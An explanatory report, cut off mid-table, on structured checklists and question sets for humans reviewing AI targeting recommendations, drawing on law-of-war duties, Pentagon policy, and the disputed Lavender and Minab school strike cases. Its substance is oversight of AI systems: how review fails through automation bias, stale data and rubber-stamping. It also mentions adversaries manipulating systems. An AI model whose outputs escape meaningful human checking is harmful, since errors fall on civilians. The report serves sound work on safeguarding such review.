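# Structured decision aids for human review of AI targeting and risk-assessment recommendations

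## What structured decision aids are and which AI recommendations they review

A structured decision aid is a fixed set of items or questions that a person works through before making a decision. Pilots use one before take-off, and surgical teams use one before the first incision. Armed forces and security services have a newer use for such aids, which is reviewing recommendations from software that proposes targets for attack or rates the risk posed by travellers and suspects. A human reviewer must accept each recommendation, reject it or send it back for more work.

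An officer in a targeting cell, the staff group that prepares strikes, might see a recommendation on screen with a grid reference, an outline around a walled compound, the label "weapons storage", a confidence figure of 87 per cent, two satellite images and a reference to an intercepted phone call. Below it are a suggested weapon and three buttons. The officer has to decide whether the compound is a weapons store, whether the law permits an attack on it, and whether the material on the screen is enough to answer either question. The officer cannot answer these questions from the confidence figure. Depending on how engineers built the system, the figure may mean only that shapes in the image resemble shapes that annotators once marked as storage sites, and it may not reflect whether a family moved in last week.

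A structured decision aid sets in advance the list of things an officer checks. Without one, two officers will check different things about that compound, and a month later neither may be able to reconstruct what they checked.

### Where the software enters the targeting cycle

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to propose targets, ratings or courses of action to a person who decides. Militaries use these systems in the targeting cycle, the process of turning a commander's aims into strikes and using the results to inform the next round. American joint doctrine divides the cycle into six phases. The Joint Staff revised that doctrine in April 2026, and the new version includes a chapter on a future in which AI initiates actions under human monitoring. The latest edition available to the public is from 2018, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting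 Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report.

In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and gives guidance. In the second, analysts develop targets by finding a candidate, working out what it does, checking the intelligence behind it, and validating it against the law and the commander's guidance before adding it to a list. In the third, planners match each target with a weapon and estimate the effects. The US military has a set procedure for estimating harm to civilians, called the collateral damage methodology. In the fourth phase, the commander decides and assigns forces. Those forces plan and carry out the mission in the fifth, and analysts assess the damage in the sixth. When a target appears at short notice, crews run a compressed loop within the fifth phase (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess).

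AI can contribute most to target development, where there are more images, intercepts and reports than analysts can examine. It can also suggest weapons, track a moving vehicle and compare pictures taken before and after a strike, so a reviewer may see AI output at several points in the targeting cycle. If someone accepts a wrong label during target development, the error carries forward, because the planner who picks the weapon sees an entry on a validated list and has little reason to recheck it.

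The Maven Smart System is the current American example. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, and it now combines intelligence feeds into one picture that staff use to develop targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as software built for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or direct large numbers of drones in real time.

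It is hard for outsiders to establish how much such software contributed to particular strikes in that war. In February 2026 an American strike hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, states that US forces mistook the school for a military target and that an AI targeting system, which it does not name, played a part in the planning. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, declined to discuss the strike but said that target development still relies less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and other investigation by people. The government has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether software, an outdated record or an analyst's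 misreading put the school on the target list.

Michael's account and the report about the planning are compatible. In a mixed process, the AI supplies part of the case for a target and people supply the rest. The reviewer then needs to know which parts came from the AI, and whether the people reached theirs independently or merely repeated its output. The AI's share will probably grow. NDTV reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting.

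### The law that a targeting reviewer serves

Three duties from the law of armed conflict apply to every recommendation to attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. The United States never ratified that treaty, but it accepts the core of all three duties as binding.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building counts as a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. For the compound on the officer's screen, this means that "weapons storage" has to be true now, and a label that was correct months ago does not justify an attack. Recognising the type of building is also not enough, since an old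 barracks may house refugees and a school may house a command post.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker expects. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and the law gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Software can estimate how many people sleep in the houses near a rocket store, but the commander has to make the value judgement about whether that number is excessive for the advantage of destroying the rockets.

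The duty to take precautions in attack requires doing everything feasible to verify a target and to spare civilians. It covers the choice of weapon and timing, warnings where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty requires more of those who have more means available. If a drone could check a compound again within the hour, and nothing forces a decision sooner, the officer should probably request that check.

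Lawyers apply these duties by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a much-cited version of this standard in 2003, when it tried Stanislav Galić, a general who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

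This standard protects an officer who reasoned well from information that later proved false, but not one who had the warning sign available and never looked at it. AI makes it harder to decide what counts as "available", because a system may hold a recent image of children in the courtyard that no screen ever displayed. It is also unsettled how far a commander may reasonably rely on software when nobody has told him its error rate. The Pentagon's stated view, which a defense official gave to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, is that responsibility still rests with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

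Police and border officers who review risk scores do much the same on-screen task as people who review targeting recommendations, but they work under other bodies of law, mainly human rights, privacy and administrative law.

### Four kinds of aid

Designers have four basic forms to choose from. The examples below are inventions for the compound case.

| Kind | What the reviewer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
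| Checklist | Confirms items one by one, usually with yes or no | "Location compared with the current no-strike list: yes / no" |
| Question set | Gives a reasoned answer to each item | "What evidence, apart from the system's label, shows military use of this building now?" |
| Scored instrument | Picks answers that carry points, which a fixed rule turns into a result | "Newest image under a day old, 0 points; up to a week, 1; older, 2. Send back at 4 points or more over all items." |
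| Structured professional judgement | Rates a fixed list of factors, then reaches the overall conclusion without a formula | "Rate image age, independence of sources and civilian presence as low, moderate or high concern. State your conclusion and the reasons for it." |

A checklist works best for steps that people know how to do but sometimes forget. However, a tired reviewer can tick every box without reading the items. A question set takes longer to complete, which makes it harder to fake. An officer who has to name evidence other than the AI's label will notice if there is none.

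The scored instrument and structured professional judgement differ in how the answers become a decision. Adding up points is a form of mechanical combination, in which a fixed rule ensures that the same answers always give the same result. Structured professional judgement, which clinicians developed largely for assessing the risk of violence, specifies what the assessor must consider but lets the assessor decide how to weigh it. Real aids mix these forms. Many also contain a gate question, which stops the process if the answer is unsatisfactory, whatever the other answers are. "Is this location on the no-strike list?" is an obvious candidate, because no amount of fresh imagery should outweigh a yes.

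### Two ways to misjudge a machine

Whatever its form, a decision aid has to guard against two opposite errors. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the reviewer to reject it. Algorithm aversion is rejecting output because a machine produced it, even when it is sound.

Both definitions are narrower than everyday use of the terms. An officer who approves a strike on a false label, with nothing on the screen or within reach to contradict it, has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Better information would help that officer, while urging scepticism would achieve little. An officer who rejects the compound because both images are three weeks old has not shown algorithm aversion either. A rough way to tell bias from sound judgement is to imagine that a human analyst had submitted the same proposal with the same evidence. If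 the officer would have decided differently, the decision was based partly on the proposal's source when it should have been based on the evidence.

Accepting bad recommendations and rejecting good ones also require different remedies, and fixing one error can worsen the other. Training that focuses on the machine's failures may lead reviewers to reject good recommendations, including correct warnings that civilians are present. An aid that has reviewers check the evidence item by item at least draws their attention away from whether to trust the machine in general.

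### How governments word the human role

Official policies all promise that people will stay involved, but their terms differ more than they first appear to. The American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and the department reissued in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment, Breaking Defense reported. This requirement concerns design and does not specify when the judgment takes place, so a commander may exercise it hours before a weapon picks out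 a particular vehicle.

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy on AI, asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. NATO's 2021 strategy commits members to develop and use AI applications with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with clear human responsibility. Of the three official wordings, NATO's most plainly covers decision support, because it refers to AI applications in general while the others refer to weapons.

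The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many states have since adopted it in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, without agreeing on a definition. Most definitions require the person to understand the system, know the situation in which it will operate, and have the time and means to intervene. American negotiators have resisted the phrase. They argue that "control" suggests operating the weapon by hand, when the aim should be that the weapon carries out the commander's intention. Critics find the American wording too loose. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of autonomous weapons.

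For decision support, the choice between the terms "judgment" and "control" matters less than the adjective attached to them, such as "meaningful", "appropriate" or "context-appropriate". An officer who must press a button before any strike can go ahead has full control in the formal sense, even if they press it every time after four seconds. Any stricter standard has to come from the adjective, but none of these adjectives specifies what the officer must look at or for how long. A decision aid is one way to turn the adjective into something an auditor can check.

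Officials sometimes promise more human involvement than the policies guarantee. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, as NDTV reported, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and the official who spoke to NOTUS attributed a similar guarantee to Directive 3000.09. The directive does not contain such a guarantee, because it sets out how senior officials may approve autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator.

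### Why Directive 3000.09 leaves decision support aside

That same definition explains why most readers think the directive doesn't cover software such as Maven. A decision support system proposes a target and a person approves it, so the software doesn't engage targets itself or act without further human intervention. Habit reinforces this reading, because officials and analysts, as CSIS observes, still picture the drone or loitering munition that delivers the force when they speak of an autonomous weapon. The enclosures to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) also fit that picture, since they cover testing weapon systems, reviewing certain ones before approval, and assigning responsibilities.

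The exclusion is not clear-cut, because the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It lists cueing potential targets to operators and ranking them among the functions of these weapons, and Maven does something very close to that. The usual answer is that the directive refers to functions of a weapon system, and a targeting platform on a headquarters server is not part of any one weapon. That reading of the text is defensible, but it makes coverage depend more on where the code runs than on how it affects the decision.

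Bondar and Mande want the definition to include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or in the software that commands one. Taken literally, this would still exclude a system in which an officer approves each strike. They also claim that it would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, but that class is much wider and does not follow from their definition. Either way, the boundary depends on the quality of the review. Software counts as decision support because a person intervenes, and if that person approves strikes by reflex, the software is in effect selecting the targets.

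In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for lawful use and asks for systems that people can monitor and correct. It defines "controllability" and "steerability" but no term for human judgment or human control, and it mentions human oversight only once, to complain that competitors neglect it. A separate clause may matter more for decision support because it called for a general policy on AI in national security systems within the same 90 days and did not limit that policy to weapons. A classified annex was due on the same timetable, so some of the new rules may stay secret.

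Soon after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that adversaries would manipulate systems into causing friendly fire or civilian harm. That danger applies to a targeting database as much as to a drone. On 10 June the Senate's armed services committee approved defense bill language that stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility. The same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Outside government, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

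The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early October, so the January 2023 edition remains the latest public text. An officer who reviews the compound under that edition must meet the three legal duties, but the directive contains no instructions on what the review must include.

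## Finding where an AI recommendation can be wrong

Whoever designs a review must first work out where a recommendation can go wrong and who is in a position to notice, because a question can help catch only the errors that someone has anticipated. A designer who knows that buildings change hands may ask, "How old is the newest image?", and that question may save a family that moved into a walled compound last week. It will not help if engineers trained the software on mislabelled pictures, because the officer cannot discover that from the screen.

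Wolf's law journal article *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) offers a usable way to locate errors. It divides the use of targeting software into stages and examines how a civilian could end up as the target at each one. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage, because careless work at one can undo careful work at another. In his example, planners study a factory thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is a military objective, but their superiors then order the pilots to bomb from so high up that they hit a similar-looking civilian factory.

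### The stages of a recommendation

The first step is legal qualification, in which commanders and their lawyers decide which people or objects count as lawful targets, either case by case or for a whole class, such as all active fighters of a named group. The typical error is defining a class too broadly. If "members" includes the clerks of a ministry that the group runs, civilians can end up on the list even when every later step works perfectly. The reviewer at the screen cannot see this error, because fighters and clerks are both labelled "member". Only the people who approved the class can correct it. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI at this stage, so people would usually make the mistake and the software would then repeat it thousands of times.

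Next, someone chooses the method for sorting candidates into targets and non-targets. Soldiers can do it when they meet people face to face, analysts can do it from files, or software can propose targets for an operator to confirm. Every method makes mistakes, but the error at this stage is to choose one that goes wrong more often than an available alternative, or one that nobody has tested in the place where it will be used. Wolf stresses that software is not necessarily the worse choice. An officer who sees one recommendation at a time cannot judge how often the method goes wrong, so only the people who buy, test and authorise the system, who hold the test results, can see this error.

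Wolf sees the hardest problems in the choice of features, the signs by which the method sorts. Some features are the facts that make something a lawful target. If a group's ammunition carriers are targets because they carry ammunition, a camera that detects the ammunition detects the legal ground itself. Many systems instead depend on proxies, which are signs that only tend to accompany the legal ground. A uniform is a very good proxy in a war between regular armies, but against a group that wears none, designers combine many weak signs. In Wolf's hypothetical example with ten such signs, a person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the group, and a person who shows nine has a probability of 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing. A single contrary sign, such as being a woman, might cut the probability to 0.1 per cent.

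Proxies usually fail because civilians share them. Wolf cites media reports about Israeli software that mention frequent changes of phone and address as signs of membership, but families who flee bombing may well do both. Training data can cause the same problem. If the known targets came mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another, the software may learn to treat ethnicity as a sign and wrongly flag civilians from the first group. A reviewer can spot an implausible proxy if the screen lists the signs behind a flag. But a reviewer cannot tell from one case how predictive those signs are. Someone upstream has to check many past flags and establish whether each was correct.

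The cut-off score raises the same difficulty. In another of Wolf's illustrations, a system that requires every sign before flagging someone is right 99 times out of 100 but misses half of the real targets. If commanders lower the cut-off to nine-tenths of the signs, the system finds more fighters but also flags more civilians. The officer at the screen works with a cut-off that others chose, and may not know that someone recently lowered it.

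Classification sorts one particular person or building. In a classification error, the candidate never showed the signs. For example, a program may have attached an intercepted call to the wrong file or mistaken a row of water tanks for rockets. The reviewer has a real chance of catching this if the screen gives access to the original image or intercept and not just the conclusion drawn from it. Wolf describes two checks. The reviewer can run a plausibility test, which means looking at the proposal and some of the data behind it and asking whether it looks right, or can judge the candidate by a feature that the software has not used. He doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time that operations allow, and he concedes that it is difficult to describe how a plausibility test would work.

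The last steps are identification and location. After software has picked a man out of a mass of phone records, somebody has to establish where he is and confirm that the person there is him. He may have given his phone to his brother. Buildings can also be misidentified. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. A crew with live video may notice such a mistake, but an officer who approved the name a day earlier cannot. Wolf points out that soldiers who meet an enemy in uniform classify and locate him at a glance, so established procedures seldom needed both steps for the same target. Software that works from records needs both, which adds another point where an error can occur. If 80 per cent of the names on a list are right and the tracking is right 90 per cent of the time, only 72 per cent of strikes will hit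 a person who belongs on the list.

### How many flags are wrong

Errors of method and features are visible only across a large number of cases. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 30,000 belong to an armed group. A classifier with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 90 per cent of the members, which is 27,000, and misses 3,000. If it also has 99 per cent specificity, it correctly leaves 99 per cent of the 970,000 non-members alone and flags the remaining 9,700. Of the 36,700 people flagged, 26 per cent are therefore flagged wrongly. The share is this high because non-members outnumber members by 32 to one, so an error rate of 1 per cent among them still produces many wrong flags.

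The phrase "false positive rate" can obscure this. Strictly, it means the share of non-members whom the system flags, here 1 per cent, but people also use it for the share of flags that are wrong, here 26 per cent. Wolf defines the rate in the first way but later illustrates it in the second, with two wrong names out of ten. An officer who hears that the false positive rate is 1 per cent will probably conclude that 99 flags in 100 are correct. For a review, the useful number is the share of flags that are wrong, measured where the system is in use.

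That share changes with the population even if the software stays the same. Suppose the army moves the classifier to a quieter province where only 5,000 people in a million belong to the group. It now flags 4,500 members and 9,950 others, so 69 per cent of its flags are wrong, although the screen may look the same as before.

A second check can bring the share down a long way or hardly at all. The table starts from the original 36,700 flags.

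| Check on each flag | Members still flagged | Others still flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26.4% |
| Independent evidence; passes 95% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 25,650 | 970 | 3.6% |
| Partly shared evidence; passes 95% of true flags and 50% of false ones | 25,650 | 4,850 | 15.9% |
| The same data again; passes 95% of both | 25,650 | 9,215 | 26.4% |

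Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, explains the pattern. Before any flag, the odds that a random resident is a member are 30,000 to 970,000, or about 0.03 to 1. A flag is 90 times as likely for a member as for anyone else (0.90 divided by 0.01), which raises the odds to about 2.8 to 1. The independent check is 9.5 times as likely to pass a member as a non-member (0.95 divided by 0.10), which raises them to about 26 to 1. A check that passes both groups equally often leaves the odds unchanged, even though it takes just as many hours and puts the same signature in the file.

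In this calculation, independence means that, among non-members, people the classifier wrongly flagged are no more likely to pass the check than people it did not flag. Rereading the same data breaks this condition. If thousands of false flags come from phones that fighters have sold, an analyst who opens the phone records will find the same suspicious calls and agree with the classifier. An analyst who asks a human source in the neighbourhood to identify the phone's current user has a good chance of finding the mistake.

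Real evidence is seldom fully independent, and counting sources does little to show how independent it is. The officer reviewing the compound has two satellite images and an intercepted call. If both images were taken the same morning, they amount to one look at the yard. If a linguist marked the call as suspicious because the software had already flagged the compound, that marking only repeats the flag. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting, and AI makes it easier to produce because its labels end up in databases, summaries and briefings with no sign of where they came from. For each item, the officer needs to know whether it would have looked the same if the software had never flagged the compound.

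The figures also help determine which checks the law requires a force to make. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes, a more exact test than the usual "practicable". In the invented territory, the independent check removes 8,730 wrongly listed people, but it also removes 1,350 real members and takes staff time for 36,700 inquiries. A commander can weigh these effects only if somebody has measured the error rate, so Wolf makes measuring it the first precaution for any system that relies on combined proxies. He adds that halving the errors of a system that is wrong twice in ten does far more good than halving those of one that is wrong once in a hundred, so a force may be required to run a check on the first system that it could skip on the second.

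### Lavender

The best-known dispute about such a list concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the army had used a system called Lavender to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In Wolf's summary of the report, the software analysed data on most of the territory's 2.33 million residents, rated nearly every one of them from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and proposed those above a threshold. An operator then checked only that the person was male, since the groups had no known female operatives and a woman on the list was therefore an error. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when a listed man reached his home, and an attack followed. Abraham's sources said reviews took about 20 seconds, which is a problem of workload as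 well as evidence.

The Israel Defense Forces rejected this account in a statement that same week, denying that they use any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. They said the system was a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on members of armed groups up to date, not a list of people approved for attack. They added that their directives require analysts to examine each proposed target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. Israel has also argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says officers verify targets just as they would without the software. Wolf treats the facts as disputed and uses the reported version only as an illustration.

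The two sides disagree about how much checking took place and what the software was for. For anyone designing a review, it is just as important to know what evidence the analysts consulted that was not already in the database, and neither account settles this. If the +972 report is accurate, they consulted almost none. If the Israeli military's statement is accurate, a second examination did take place, but the military has not disclosed the sources for that examination, so we cannot tell whether it resembled the second row of the table or the fourth.

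Wolf offers the check for sex as a hypothetical example of a reviewer applying a feature that the software has not used. Its value depends on how many of the people wrongly flagged are women. In the invented territory, suppose that all members are men and half of the 9,700 people wrongly flagged are women. The check then removes 4,850 names, and the share of wrong flags falls from 26 to 15 per cent. But a classifier trained on known operatives, all of them men, would probably treat being female as strong evidence against membership. It would flag few women, and most of those because of clerical errors. If women made up 5 per cent of those wrongly flagged, the check would leave 25 per cent of the list wrong. In either case, the check does nothing for male civilians on the list.

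Abraham's sources described people wrongly flagged in this way. They included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, men who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people who used a phone that an operative had once owned. The police and civil defence cases suggest a problem with the choice of features, or with the legal class if someone had counted such workers as members when preparing the training data. The shared names and second-hand phones caused errors of identification. A reviewer with the source material and a few minutes might catch a second-hand phone, but fixing the features was up to the people who trained the system.

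### The school in Minab

The American strike on the school in Minab on 28 February 2026 involved a building and an old record rather than a score. Much of what the public knows about its causes comes from leaks. In March a preliminary military assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). In mid-October *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials called the full inquiry nearly complete, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. The government had still not named the causes on 22 November, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site that drew on The Atlantic.

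Death counts differ, partly because many bodies were hard to identify. Iranian state media reported 168 dead in the first days, and Amnesty International (2026) used that figure as the total. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered it to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian harm, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, although an older passage in the same record gives 152 dead and 117 children. NPR's March report gives at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175. Egypt Independent cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 adults. That toll probably comes from mistaking the early total for a count of children, since the prosecutor's list has only 120 pupils.

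The leaked accounts agree most closely that the targeting data was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility. An analyst had recorded changes there in 2019, but in a system not linked to that database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays these points from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that also describes the missed note.

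Targeting staff reportedly relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. That would date the images to around 2019, but The Washington Post (2026), working with outside experts, found that separate entrances had appeared by early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The images may have been older than reported. Or they may have shown a walled-off plot with a playground that nobody recognised as a school. In that case, the images might have met a rule limiting their age, but a second interpreter could have caught the mistake.

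It is still disputed whether a reviewer at the screen could have known about the problem. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that staff ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If so, the problem was visible when the decision was made. But a targeting officer had no reason to look for the 2019 note, because it was in a system that was not connected to the one in use. The Pentagon also has teams that map where civilians are before a strike. According to officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the administration had cut these teams, and none of their members reviewed the site.

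Many headlines overstate the evidence on AI's role in the Minab school strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which ran the operation, has said that humans kept the final say over what to strike. Staff used the Maven Smart System heavily in the campaign, however, and officials close to the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel trusted it too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. The officials counted this among several contributing causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike.

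Reports about Claude, the language model that Anthropic supplies for use with Maven, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The two descriptions might refer to the same function. Neither shows that Claude proposed the school as a target. The Times also wrote that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive does not know whether or how the military used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

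"Over-reliance on AI" may also cover more than one failing. The officials in Bloomberg's report describe people who trusted software to perform a check that, by Palantir's account, it was never responsible for. CNN's sources describe people who dismissed warnings from software. Both could be true of the same headquarters if staff treated the alerts as routine because they assumed Maven would catch anything serious. But the remedies differ. If everyone assumes the software has checked the date of a record, the aid should make a named person responsible for checking it. People who click past a warning already have the information, so the aid has to make it harder for them to proceed without acting on it.

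Either way, according to the accounts, the error arose well before anything appeared on the screen. The classification was probably correct when an analyst first made it, and it became false as the site changed. Wolf does not include a separate stage for classifications that go out of date, but there should be one. The same delay after classification matters far more for a building, which can get new occupants in an afternoon, than for a fixed installation such as a runway, which keeps its function for decades.

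### Old records and no-strike lists

A record can carry several dates: when a sensor took the image, when an analyst last judged what the building was for, and when anyone last edited the entry. The most recent date may be the least informative, because a clerk who corrects a coordinate today makes a ten-year-old judgement look current. For the compound on the officer's screen, the relevant date is when someone last looked at recent evidence and concluded that the building still held weapons. If the system does not store that date, the officer cannot supply it, and the fault has to be reported to whoever maintains the database.

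The no-strike list is supposed to catch errors in the target record. It names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship, and planners compare each proposed target with it. A match ends the review, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that a place is unprotected, since it may be that nobody has added the place to the list. The list is also a poor independent check if the people who compiled it used the same databases as the people who develop targets. If those databases record a school as a naval facility, the school is unlikely to be on the list.

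That is roughly what happened in Belgrade. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress in July 1999 that the intelligence and military databases still placed it at its old address. Planners who checked the target building against those records found no embassy there. It is unclear whether the school in Minab was ever on a no-strike list. If the main database treated the whole plot as a Guard facility, a comparison may well have shown no conflict.

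Better evidence was easy to find. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had publicised itself online for years, and its play area was visible on Google Earth. A web search cannot replace surveillance, and an enemy can plant false pages, but it is independent of the military's own records because an outdated database entry does not affect what a school posts about itself. Under the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I, planners should seek more information even when their doubt is slight. They can do so only if something on the screen raises that doubt, such as an old date or a missing second source.

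According to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Bloomberg, Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and these functions have already found some anomalies. Their usefulness depends on which sources they can search. A program that only reread the main database would have found the Minab site listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility, as the planners did. A program that also searched the separate system containing the 2019 note, or compared the entry with current commercial imagery, could have flagged the error.

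## Writing the questions

A designer who knows which errors a reviewer can see can then write questions that reveal them. Two published sets of five questions show how much the wording matters. One is part of the US military's collateral damage methodology and predates the Maven software. The other is a script that an Australian author proposed in 2026 for AI-recommended targets. Both lead to the same decision, whether to attack, so comparing them item by item shows what an AI recommendation adds to the reviewer's work.

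### The five basic questions

At its simplest, the American methodology is five questions that someone must answer before attacking any target. The public can read two editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, from 2009 and 2015. Newer editions followed in 2018 and 2021.

The first question in the 2009 edition is whether the officer can positively identify the object. Positive identification means reasonable certainty that an object with a known function and location is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when and how a force may attack). To answer, the officer therefore needs the object's location, its function and a legal conclusion. For the walled compound, the screen provides only the location and function.

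The second question is whether civilians, protected buildings, human shields or serious environmental hazards are within range of the weapon's effects. To answer it, an analyst needs a provisional choice of weapon, the no-strike list and recent images. The 2009 edition allowed images up to 90 days old, or 180 if nothing suggested the area had changed. The third question is whether another weapon or method would spare those people and objects and still accomplish the mission. Answering it requires someone who knows the alternatives.

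If no alternative will do, the fourth question is how many civilian casualties the attack would probably cause. Analysts calculate this from estimates of how many people occupy each kind of building by day and by night. This figure leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers. In both editions, the Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the result as ground truth.

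The fifth question has two parts. The first is whether the expected harm is excessive for the military advantage, which is the legal test of proportionality. The second is whether the rules of engagement require a higher level of command to decide. The analyst estimates the harm, and if the estimate crosses a threshold, the commander who would otherwise approve the strike must pass the decision up. The President or the Secretary of Defense sets the thresholds. If they give no guidance, the head of a command such as Central Command may set them. According to the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), targets classed as "sensitive" need the approval of the President or the Secretary.

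In 2015, one trigger for referring a decision to a higher authority was a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The Pentagon removed that number from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, so outsiders can no longer use the 2015 text to work out when a decision must go to a higher authority.

The 2015 edition also changed the first question from "can I identify this?" to whether someone has established positive identification. The Joint Chiefs explained that identification is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates civilian harm. This division of labour is sensible, because that analyst may never see the intelligence behind the target. But the new question does not require the name of the person who made the identification, the date or the evidence, so it is easier to answer yes after a glance at a status field. If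 an AI label has passed through target development unchallenged, the analyst will find a completed identification and move on to question two.

This weakness matters because both editions include a note that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification, yet nearly all the methodology's tables and calculations serve the later questions and depend on the first answer being correct. If the leaked accounts of Minab are right, an analyst could have carefully estimated the harm to neighbours and still missed the pupils, who were inside the target. The 90-day limit might have exposed the old images, but it is unclear whether the edition in force in 2026 still contains such a limit.

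### A script for targets that AI has recommended

The Australian script comes from a 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's journal for professional discussion. The article describes a commander who receives a target from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94 and has 90 seconds to decide. The ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours studying daily life around the target. The author argues that Australia's published doctrine has no settled procedure for this decision. The Defence AI policy of March 2026 sets out principles but no operational standard.

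To help fill the gap, the article proposes five questions for a legal officer to go through with the commander. The questions are not doctrine. The author calls them "exemplars only" and expects each unit to refine them.

| Subject | Five basic questions (US, 2015 edition) | The Cove's script (proposal, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
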